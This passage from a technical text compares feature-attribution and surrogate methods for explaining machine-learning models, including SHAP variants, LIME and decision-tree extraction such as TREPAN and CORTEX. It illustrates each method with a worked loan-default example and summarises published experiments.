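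The loan model can be drawn as a tree that tests first for a missed payment, or as one that tests first for high debt. Both trees give the correct risk for all four kinds of applicant. The path-dependent rule gives the declined applicant the following scores.

| Tree | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Tests missed payment first | 0.295 | 0.095 |
| Tests high debt first | 0.13 | 0.26 |

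Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders for the two trees, even though the trees compute the same function. In the first tree, when only the missed payment is known, the applicant goes to a branch where 80% of cases have high debt, so v is 0.70, as in the conditional function. When only the debt is known, the first split is unresolved, so the rule averages its two branches equally and v is 0.50, as in the marginal function. In the second tree, v matches the conditional function for debt and the marginal function for the missed payment. The path-dependent version therefore violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients. Background TreeSHAP gives 0.22 and 0.17 for both trees.

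*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) acknowledges the inconsistency and calls the path-dependent version the most widely used in practice, because it is fast. The background version used to take time proportional to the number of explained cases multiplied by the size of the reference dataset. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes a later algorithm whose running time grows with their sum rather than their product, so speed is now a weaker reason to avoid the background version. A bank that reports SHAP scores for a tree model should at least state which version it used.

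For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which computes scores for small parts of the network and passes them backwards through the layers. It has a similar fault, in that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of zero. If the network multiplies the first two and then the third, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each feature's Shapley value for the whole function is 1/3.

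Tree methods can also report interactions separately. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* computes Shapley interaction values, which give each pair of features a number. From the fixed baseline, this number is 0.4 for the loan model and zero for the second bank's model, g = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b, so interaction values can distinguish these two models, while the ordinary scores can't. But *d* features have d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so thirty features would add 435 numbers to the explanation.

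### Should a feature that the model ignores get a score?

Suppose a third bank, with the same population of applicants, ignores debt altogether and uses

h = 0.1 + 0.6a

The declined applicant's risk is now 0.7 and the average is 0.4, so SHAP divides a difference of 0.3. Marginal SHAP assigns all of it to the missed payment. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.21 to the missed payment and 0.09 to high debt. Among people with high debt, 80% have missed a payment, so their average risk is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. Learning about the debt first therefore raises the expected output by 0.18, from 0.40 to 0.58, while learning about it after the missed payment adds nothing. High debt's share is the average of 0.18 and 0, which is 0.09.

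In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but suggested computing them as if the features were independent, which amounts to using the marginal function. In 2019, Aas and colleagues accepted the definition and set out to improve the approximation. That same year, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong.

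Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for the marginal function. They distinguish an applicant's real debt from the number entered into the model. Real debt and real missed payments may have a common cause, such as losing a job. Inside the software, however, each input affects the output directly, and an analyst can change one entry and leave the rest alone. An explanation of the model concerns these changes, so the other entries should follow their usual distribution in the population, whatever value the analyst has set, as they do in the marginal function. The argument holds regardless of what causes debt in the world.

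They also explain how a feature the model ignores can get a nonzero score without contradicting Shapley's theorem. The dummy axiom is about v, and under the conditional definition v changes when the debt becomes known, even though the model h does not. Readers naturally take "unused features get zero" as a claim about the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that someone reading a fairness audit could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature its developers excluded. Conditional values are also unreliable when analysts estimate them directly from data. If no one else in the dataset shares any of an applicant's exact values, any one feature identifies the applicant, and all the features get equal scores, whatever the model is.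 Smoothing the data helps, but analysts then have to choose how much to smooth it.

One argument for the conditional function is that the marginal function runs the model on inputs that are rare or impossible in practice. If age and length of credit history are both features, the marginal function will combine a 25-year-old's age with a 40-year credit history. No such person was in the training data, so nothing constrains the model's output for that input, yet the output affects the scores. In the loan example, applicants with exactly one problem are relatively rare, and the marginal function gives them more weight than their share of the population. Aas and colleagues add that, of all guesses of the model's output from the known features alone, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error.

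*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) cites a distinction between conditional scores, which reflect how the output depends on the information a feature carries, and marginal scores, which reflect how the formula depends on the feature itself. Debt carries information about the third bank's decision, even though the bank never uses it.

The 2019 experiments could not settle whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values, because each group measured error against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's weight times its difference from the mean as the correct score, which is the marginal Shapley value for such models. Aas and colleagues reported more accurate approximations to the "true" Shapley values, by which they meant the conditional ones.

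### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argued that the choice depends on the purpose. Lundberg and Lee had earlier introduced SHAP. The four recommend the marginal version for explanations that are true to the model, which describe the particular function in use. Explanations that are true to the data describe relationships in the world that the model has picked up, and for these they recommend spreading credit among correlated features, as the conditional version does.

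For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional SHAP scores, then replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with the population average. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is the change that setting the feature to its average would produce. But it confirms that conditional scores can direct an applicant to features that have no effect on the decision.

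For the second, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and discard the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal SHAP did. A biologist looking for genes to test further would prefer the conditional ranking, because it may be partly accidental which gene the Lasso keeps.

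Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that itself shares weight among correlated features, and explained it with marginal SHAP. This approach found the genes about as well as the conditional calculation did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model of five-year mortality on data from 25,535 people without giving it body mass index. Conditional SHAP still assigned importance to the index, because it correlated with features such as waist size. They suggest this could help detect bias when a model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic its developers excluded. But a non-zero conditional score doesn't show whether the model uses the characteristic directly or only uses something correlated with it. They also acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can find stand-ins.

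For someone defending a lending decision, the marginal version usually fits better. The third bank's applicant gains nothing by paying off the debt, so a score of 0.09 for debt would be misleading. The fixed baseline can be even better when the applicant has a particular comparison in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change. In the original loan model, that means comparing the applicant with someone who has also missed a payment, which attributes the whole difference of 0.5 to high debt.

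*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead fills in the unknown features according to what would happen in the world if someone changed the known ones. At the third bank, debt then gets 0.09 if high debt causes people to miss payments, and 0 if job loss causes both. This is more informative than either of the usual versions, but the bank would need to know which of these causal relationships is true.

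*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software uses the marginal version and that SHAP's original authors came to favour it. However, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an "ongoing debate" over which version to use, and works with the conditional one.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

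Marginal SHAP gives zero to every feature that the model does not use, but it can also give zero to a feature that the model does use. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows this with a two-feature model.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), and all four inputs are equally likely. The features are therefore independent, and the marginal and conditional functions agree. The average output is 0.75. With x₁ known to be 1 the output is 1, and with only x₂ known to be 1 the average is (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. The contributions are

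x₁: 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 when first, 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 when second, average 0

x₂: 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.5 when first, 1 − 1 = 0 when second, average 0.25

Yet x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever the value of x₂. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some sufficient reason, a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output. Here the only sufficient reason is x₁ = 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. But x₂ gets the whole score of 0.25, and x₁ gets zero.

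They give similar examples for models with continuous inputs and outputs, so the problem does not come from sudden jumps. An earlier article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives a more practical example. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, and the prediction for any honours student is 1. The article compares two models that differ only in their predictions for arts students who are not on the honours programme. For an honours student in the sciences, whose prediction is the same under both, honours status gets the largest score under one model and zero under the other.

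How often this happens is less clear. The same article checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features and found none in which every relevant feature scored zero and every irrelevant one had a nonzero score. Milder mismatches between score and relevance were very common, and the most frequent kind occurred in over 99% of the functions.

### Scores based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function. Theirs sets v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. In their two-feature example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Under this definition, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The definition also works for categories that have no numerical order, such as types of disease.

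When the output is the loan decision, the declined applicant's missed payment and high debt each get 0.5 at the first bank, because neither guarantees a refusal without the other. At the second bank, whose model is g, a missed payment alone brings the risk to 0.5 and guarantees a refusal, so it gets 1 and high debt gets 0. Unlike the fixed-baseline scores, the corrected scores therefore show that paying off the debt would help only at the first bank.

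The corrected scores can also omit a feature's influence on the estimated risk. At the first bank, an applicant with a missed payment and low debt gets a loan, and low debt alone guarantees it, so the corrected scores are 1 for low debt and 0 for the missed payment. Marginal SHAP, applied to the estimated risk, gives −0.23 for low debt and +0.12 for the missed payment. Only the SHAP scores show that the missed payment counted against the applicant, which could matter if the bank also used the estimated risk to set the interest rate.

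The corrected scores are no easier to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) finds that value functions of this kind are at least as hard to compute as the usual ones. Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, approximates the Shapley formula by sampling. For complex models, it also checks a guarantee only against a sample of the model's inputs and outputs, so "guarantees the output" means only that the sample contained no counterexample.

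They compared the two programs on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, with 50 test cases for each table and 20 for the digits. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the features each program ranks highest. When they ranked SHAP's scores by size, ignoring the sign, the average agreement ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a four-feature dataset of iris flowers. It was 0.2 or lower on five of the eleven datasets.

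Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results. This conclusion is too strong for the iris data and for two other datasets where agreement was 0.5 or more, although chance agreement is more likely when there are few features. The comparison shows that a SHAP ranking is often a poor guide to which features guarantee a decision. Because the two programs are designed to measure different quantities, their disagreement can't show that SHAP measures its own quantity badly.

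### Average effect and logical relevance

The main reply to the counterexample relies on this difference. A Shapley value is an average of contributions that may be positive or negative. *Null importance* (2026) points out that these can cancel, so a feature with a score of zero may still have contributed.

The scores for the individual baselines show the cancellation. Against the baseline (0, 0), whose output is −0.5, x₁ gets a score of +0.5. Against (0, 1), whose output is 1.5, it gets −0.5. The other two baselines already have x₁ = 1, so they give it zero. Setting x₁ to 1 raises the output in one comparison and lowers it in the other, and its average effect is zero. The model does use x₂, which changes the output by 2 when x₁ is 0.

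*InstaSHAP* (2025) makes a related point about relying on a single input: a function such as a cosine is zero at some points but still depends on its variable. To find out whether a feature matters to the model, one should look at how its score varies over many inputs. In the counterexample, the score of x₁ is 0 at (1, 1) and (0, 1), +0.5 at (1, 0) and −0.5 at (0, 0). An engineer who looked at all four cases would see this variation, but a customer who receives only the explanation for (1, 1) would not.

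*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) had already addressed the objection that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. It argues that people adopted Shapley values because of what the scores were supposed to mean, and quotes a 2010 paper that promoted the method by promising that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

That assurance is true of a feature that never affects the model's output, provided the value function is marginal or uses a fixed baseline. But an applicant who reads "no influence on the prediction" is likely to think it means that the feature could not have changed this particular output, and the assurance is false in that sense. A bank can avoid the misunderstanding by describing the score as an average effect relative to a stated group, and by testing separately whether changing the feature would alter the decision.

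## Fitting a simple linear model around one case: LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) scores features by fitting a linear model to the original model's outputs near one case. It generates nearby inputs by altering copies of that case, and gives more weight in the fit to copies that are closer to it. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the original model's inputs and outputs.

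### The algorithm

The version that Ribeiro and colleagues published has six steps.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which parts a copy keeps. The original is all ones.
2. Make a large number of copies, removing a random selection of parts from each.
3. Run the model f on every copy z.
4. Give each copy the weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a number called the kernel width. A small σ makes the weights fall quickly with distance.
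5. Find the linear model g that minimises Σ π × (f(z) − g(z′))² while using at most K parts. A regression method called the Lasso picks the K parts, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.
6. Report the coefficients.

When LIME explains a prediction about a text, the parts it weighs are words. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and classified 94% of the test posts correctly. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

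For an image, an algorithm first groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches, and LIME greys out some of the patches in each copy of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a photograph of an acoustic guitar that an image network had classified as an electric one. The patches with the largest coefficients covered the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable. Explaining each image prediction took about ten minutes, compared with under three seconds for a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees.

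Table rows are harder, because the model needs a value in every column. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the standard software, which cuts each numerical feature into four bins, each containing a quarter of the training data. To make each copy, the software picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from that bin. The copy gets a 1 for the feature if its bin matches the applicant's, and a 0 otherwise. A coefficient therefore describes the difference between being inside a range, such as "income between £22,000 and £31,000", and being outside it.

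### How near is "local"?

The loan example has only four possible inputs, so we can fit the line to all of them instead of a random sample. The declined applicant gets a weight of 1, the two applicants who differ in one feature get *w*, and the applicant with neither problem gets *w*². LIME's formula produces these weights if D² is the number of changed features, with w = exp(−1/σ²). The fitted coefficients are

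missed payment: 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + w)

high debt: 0.1 + 0.4/(1 + w)

The fraction 1/(1 + w) is the share of the total weight that falls on cases with the other problem.

| w | Missed payment | High debt | Line's risk for the declined applicant (model: 0.80) | Line's risk for neither problem (model: 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.76 | −0.08 |
| Close to 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

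With equal weights, the coefficients match the Shapley values for the baseline with neither problem. As *w* approaches 0, they approach the gradient. Every row is a correct least-squares fit to the same model around the same applicant, so "local" is undefined until someone chooses a width.

The choice affects what a reader would conclude. Subtracting the first row's debt coefficient from 0.80 gives 0.50, which is misleading in the same way as the earlier attribution of (0.40, 0.30). Subtracting the last row's debt coefficient gives 0.30, the model's actual output once the debt is paid off. But the last row's linear model also gives the applicant with neither problem a risk of −0.30, which is impossible.

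Fitting at several widths can reveal an interaction. The second bank's model, g = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b, is linear, so LIME's coefficients for it are 0.40 and 0.30 at every width. The coefficients for the first bank's model change with the width, although the two models have identical Shapley values from this baseline.

The software's default settings do not settle the choice of width. For a table with *d* features, Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), in a kernel that divides D² by twice the squared width. A copy that differs from the applicant in every feature then has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, however many features there are, so the weighting is barely local. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as 0.75√d, which would reduce this weight to 0.41.

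The default width for images can be far too narrow. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports a width of 0.25 and takes D² to be the number of missing patches. A copy with one missing patch then has a weight of exp(−16), about one ten-millionth. A stated width can't be interpreted without knowing the distance measure. With cosine distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues use for text, the same width would give a copy missing one of 20 patches a weight of 0.99.

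Researchers also change the default settings. The standard software makes 5,000 copies of a table row, but *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes tests with 200 copies and a width of 0.1.

### Random samples, unrealistic copies and arbitrary parts

Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME on the same case can give different explanations. Tan and colleagues ran it twice on one image, with 16,384 copies each time, and the two explanations had an overlap below 0.4 on a scale where 1 means identical.

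They trace this mainly to the narrow kernel. If an image has 20 patches and LIME keeps or removes each with equal probability, only about one copy in 50,000 keeps at least 19. Most runs of 16,384 copies will contain no such copy, and all other copies have almost no weight. The software also uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. When the weights are tiny, the penalty outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero. In the loan example, with 1,250 copies of each kind of applicant, a width of 0.25 and the usual penalty, both coefficients would be below 0.0001. The gradient values in the last row of the table appear only without the penalty.

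Sampling noise is a much smaller problem with wide kernels. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with a fixed kernel width and no penalty, the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. At the default width for tabular data, 5,000 copies are usually enough to make the penalty's effect negligible.

More copies do not help if the copies are unrealistic. LIME draws each feature of a table row separately, so it ignores correlations between features. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this among the causes of inconsistent explanations. In the loan example, separate draws would make all four kinds of applicant equally common, although only 20% of real applicants have exactly one problem. If we also weight the cases by their real shares, the coefficients at w = 0.5 fall from (0.47, 0.37) to (0.43, 0.33). For images, the result depends on whether we make the removed patches grey, black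 or blurred, much as integrated gradients depend on the baseline.

LIME's explanation also depends on how a feature's range is divided into bins. Suppose a model is linear in a feature whose values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the applicant's value is 1. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's coefficient is the model's weight multiplied by the difference between the mean of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins' means. With four bins, this difference is about 3.3. With five, the applicant is in the middle bin and the difference is zero, so the feature drops out of the explanation even though the model has not changed.

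With binning, any two applicants who share all their bins also get the same LIME explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different risks. Some of a model's behaviour may not correspond to any set of parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Removing patches of a photograph cannot show that its overall colour was the reason for the label.

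### Testing LIME on simple models

Garreau and von Luxburg reasoned that a method that fails on models people already understand can't be trusted on complicated ones. The standard version of LIME for tabular data passes some of their tests. Apart from sampling noise, it satisfies the dummy and linearity axioms. When the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for each feature is proportional to the model's weight for it, although the factor depends on the bins and can be zero or negative.

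For non-linear models, the sign of a LIME coefficient can depend on the kernel width. In a model trained on wine data, one feature counted for the prediction at some widths and against it at others. A change in sign is more serious than a change in size, because a customer could be told that a feature helped them when another width would have shown that it hurt.

Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), used a slightly different kernel, based on the actual distance between the copies and the case. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, a kernel width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features have equally large weights in the model. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. In the standard software, the width has no effect on the coefficients LIME gives for a linear model, so this failure comes from the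 modified kernel.

Later work extended the theory to text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives formulas for the coefficients and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth image models, a patch's coefficient is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

### One account of LIME, SHAP and gradients

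In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight popular attribution methods all fit a linear model to the original model around one input. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and in what the linear model has to match. Six of the eight are below.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random changes | The model's gradients |
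| SmoothGrad | Larger random changes | The model's gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input, scaled down towards zero | The model's gradients |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | The model's outputs |
| LIME | Random sets of features removed, weighted by closeness | The model's outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features removed, weighted by the Shapley formula | The model's outputs |

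On this account, two methods can disagree about a case without either being wrong, because they approximate the model over different sets of inputs. The account does not cover some methods, such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one set of inputs, there is another set on which its largest error is at least as big as the gap between the model and the closest linear model. In the loan example this gap is 0.1, because the equal-weight line misses all four risks by 0.1 and no line has a smaller largest error. The line for *w* close to 0 gets three of the risks right but misses the fourth by 0.4.

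A test that compares attribution methods can favour whichever method alters features in the same way as the test. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients performed best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad performed best.

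Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that return the model's own weights when the model is linear. For continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad do so, while LIME and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to know the effect of a small change. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know how much a feature contributed relative to a baseline, since that contribution should depend on the feature's value. The user still has to choose the set of inputs, which Han and colleagues leave to the context.

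### Repairs

In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey variants of LIME and sort the problems these variants address into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and speed. They warn that solving one problem can make another worse.

Tan and colleagues build the weights into the sampling by keeping each part with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), whereas LIME removes parts at random and then gives most copies almost no weight. At w = 0.5 in the loan example, each problem would stay in two-thirds of the copies. This method approaches the same answer as LIME with far fewer copies, but it still needs a sensible width. At a width of 0.25, an image with 20 patches would lose a patch only about once in 440,000 copies. Another of their versions adds small random changes to the image itself, so there is no need to choose a fill colour.

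DLIME uses real training cases similar to the applicant instead of artificial copies. Repeated runs always agree because it involves no random sampling, but its explanations can still fit the model poorly. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measured fidelity by R², which is 1 when the surrogate matches the model's outputs perfectly and 0 when it does no better than a constant. On a dataset of Californian house prices, DLIME scored 0.26, slightly below standard LIME's 0.30.

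Other fixes replace LIME's linear model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* uses a piecewise linear surrogate and draws the copies closer to the case, and it reports significantly smaller errors than LIME on every dataset and model tested. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves later turned to if-then rules called anchors.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the weighted copies, convert it into a small neural network that replaces each sharp threshold with a gradual transition, and train that network further to match the model being explained. They tested the method on eight datasets, using it to explain a neural network with four hidden layers. Stability is the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means the features have the same relative scores every time.

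| Dataset | Fidelity, linear LIME | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear LIME | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than linear LIME on all of the eight datasets except Ames Housing. Much of the improvement can come from using any kind of tree. On California Housing, for example, an ordinary decision tree already reached 0.890. These figures measure the match on artificial copies rather than real cases. A flexible surrogate can overfit the copies it was trained on, so Han and colleagues' advice to check the fit on fresh copies is especially important here.

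Stability was lower than linear LIME's on all eight datasets. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this comes with using a more expressive surrogate, and that some variation may even help in finding the most faithful explanation. That may suit an engineer who can compare many runs, but it is harder to accept in lending, where an applicant who asked twice could get two different explanations for the same refusal.

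## Approximating a whole model with a decision tree or rule list

A global surrogate approximates a model over all its inputs, whereas LIME's linear model approximates it only near one case. The surrogate is usually a small decision tree or a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules applied in order. To build a tree, an engineer runs the model on a set of inputs, then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to fit the tree to the model's outputs instead of the true outcomes. The engineer should measure fidelity on fresh inputs, because a large enough tree can memorise the outputs in its training set.

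A surrogate must also be small enough to read. Vidal and Ferry write the task as minimising

L(g, h) + λR(g)

where *h* is the model, *g* is the surrogate, L measures their disagreement, R measures the surrogate's size, and λ sets the price of size. In the loan example, let L be the share of applicants for whom the two decisions differ, and let R be the number of leaves, the end points of the tree.

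| Surrogate | Leaves | Disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 1 | 40% |
| Decline if there is a missed payment | 2 | 10% |
| Decline if there is high debt | 2 | 10% |
| Decline if there are both | 3 | 0% |

The second leaf removes 30 percentage points of disagreement and the third removes another 10. With a penalty of 0.15 per leaf, two leaves are best, and the rule about missed payments ties with the rule about debt. The two rules have equal fidelity, so whether the surrogate shows missed payments or debt as what matters to the bank would depend on how the software breaks ties.

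### TREPAN

An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as the tree grows, because each split divides the cases and the lowest splits may rest on only a handful. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, which avoids this problem by generating extra inputs where needed and running the network to label them.

TREPAN starts with one leaf and repeatedly expands the leaf with the highest value of

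reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the estimated share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose the first split in the loan example is on missed payments. The leaf for applicants with a missed payment scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10, and the other leaf scores zero because it is always right. TREPAN therefore expands the missed-payment leaf next, where it can find the effect of debt.

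Before splitting a leaf, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it, using the training cases that reach the leaf and generating the rest. It then finds the best single condition and tries adding others to make an "m-of-n" split, which tests whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. The split "2 of {missed payment, high debt}" reproduces the whole loan decision in one step. Such splits keep a tree small but are harder to read, because "at least three of these six warning signs" can be met by 20 different sets of three.

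TREPAN makes a leaf final when it is highly likely that at least 95% of the inputs reaching that leaf get the same output from the network. In Craven and Shavlik's tests, the tree also stopped growing once it had 15 splits.

TREPAN generates each input by drawing every feature separately from its distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the path. Like LIME for tables, it therefore ignores correlations between features. Among real applicants with a missed payment, 80% have high debt, but among those TREPAN generates, only 50% would. This helps here because it supplies more of the rare applicants whom a one-split tree gets wrong. But with many features, some generated inputs will be impossible, and the tree may use some of its 15 splits on them.

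Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned trees from the true outcomes. All the percentages below come from held-out cases.

| Dataset | TREPAN's fidelity | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | Splits, TREPAN | Splits, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
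| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees predicted the true outcomes better than C4.5's on every dataset, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. Another algorithm that used m-of-n splits but learned from the true outcomes beat C4.5 on only two of the four datasets, so the splits can't be the whole reason for TREPAN's advantage. The extra labelled inputs probably helped, and the network may also have smoothed out some noise in the original outcomes.

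As explanations, the trees were less impressive. On the promoter data, the tree disagreed with the network on about one held-out case in seven.

### Later methods and the CORTEX comparison

Rare outcomes are a problem for surrogates, because a tree can ignore them and still have high fidelity. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, tackle this by making it more costly to mislabel members of a small class. If N_i is the number of cases in class *i*, giving one of them the label *j* costs

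C_ij = (N_i + N_j) / N_i

Suppose a network approves 900 applicants and declines 100. In CORTEX, the penalty for labelling a declined applicant "approve" is then 1,000/100 = 10, and the penalty for labelling an approved applicant "decline" is 1,000/900 ≈ 1.11. If a leaf contains eight approved applicants and two declined ones, labelling it "approve" gives a total penalty of 2 × 10 = 20 and labelling it "decline" gives 8 × 1.11 ≈ 8.9, so CORTEX labels the leaf "decline". An ordinary tree would label it "approve", which matches the network for eight of the ten applicants. CORTEX is therefore better at finding where the network declines applicants, but this can reduce its fidelity to the network.

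Kopanja and colleagues compared CORTEX with five other extractors on eight public datasets, repeating each test 100 times. These are the average results for a credit dataset of 1,000 cases, where the model was a network with two hidden layers.

| Method | Fidelity | Cases covered by a rule | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFNE | 0.65 | 99% | 570 | 1.9 |
| C4.5-PANE | 0.86 | 100% | 205 | 9.0 |
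| RxREN | 0.33 | 99% | 2 | 9.5 |
| TREPAN | 0.83 | 100% | see below | 19.3 |
| CORTEX | 0.88 | 100% | 12 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 1.00 | 100% | 38 | 6.9 |

REFNE allows at most three features in a rule, which keeps the rules short, but it needs hundreds of them and can still leave cases uncovered. On a mushroom dataset, its rules covered no cases. RxREN removes the network's less significant inputs before extracting rules. It produced only two rules for the credit data, and their predictions differed from the network's in two out of three cases.

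The fidelity figures are probably too high, because Kopanja and colleagues fitted the surrogates to the test data and appear to have scored them on the same data. The ordinary tree has a perfect score on all eight datasets, as one would expect if it had memorised the network's outputs. The comparison therefore shows how compactly each method can summarise the outputs it was fitted to, but gives little evidence of how closely it would match the network on new applicants.

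TREPAN's rule counts also look wrong. They are about 1,500 for every dataset and rise slightly from one to the next, as they would if the counter had not been reset between runs.

CORTEX produced far fewer rules than the ordinary tree on every dataset, with some loss of fidelity. A bank choosing between 12 rules and 38 would have to decide how often it could accept the shorter list being wrong about its model.

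### What a fidelity score can hide

A single fidelity score averages over all inputs. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) also defines fidelity for each leaf of a surrogate tree, as the estimated probability that the model gives the same output as the leaf. The rule "decline if there is a missed payment" has an overall fidelity of 90%, but all its errors are on applicants with a missed payment and low debt, so its fidelity is 100% in the leaf without a missed payment and 80% in the leaf with one.

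Fidelity also depends on who applies. If missed payments and high debt become independent and the four kinds of applicant become equally common, overall fidelity drops to 75%, and fidelity in the missed-payment leaf drops to 50%, even though neither the model nor the rule has changed. A bank that reports fidelity should therefore name the population, report the figure for each leaf, and measure again when its applicants change.

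State and colleagues built REASONX to answer questions about decision trees, such as what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. They note that when the tree is a surrogate, its answers apply to the original model only if fidelity is high. Even 90% fidelity may be too low. For example, under the missed-payment rule, the declined applicant could get a loan only by having no missed payment, but under the actual model, paying off the debt would be enough.

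### Fidelity to the model and accuracy about the world

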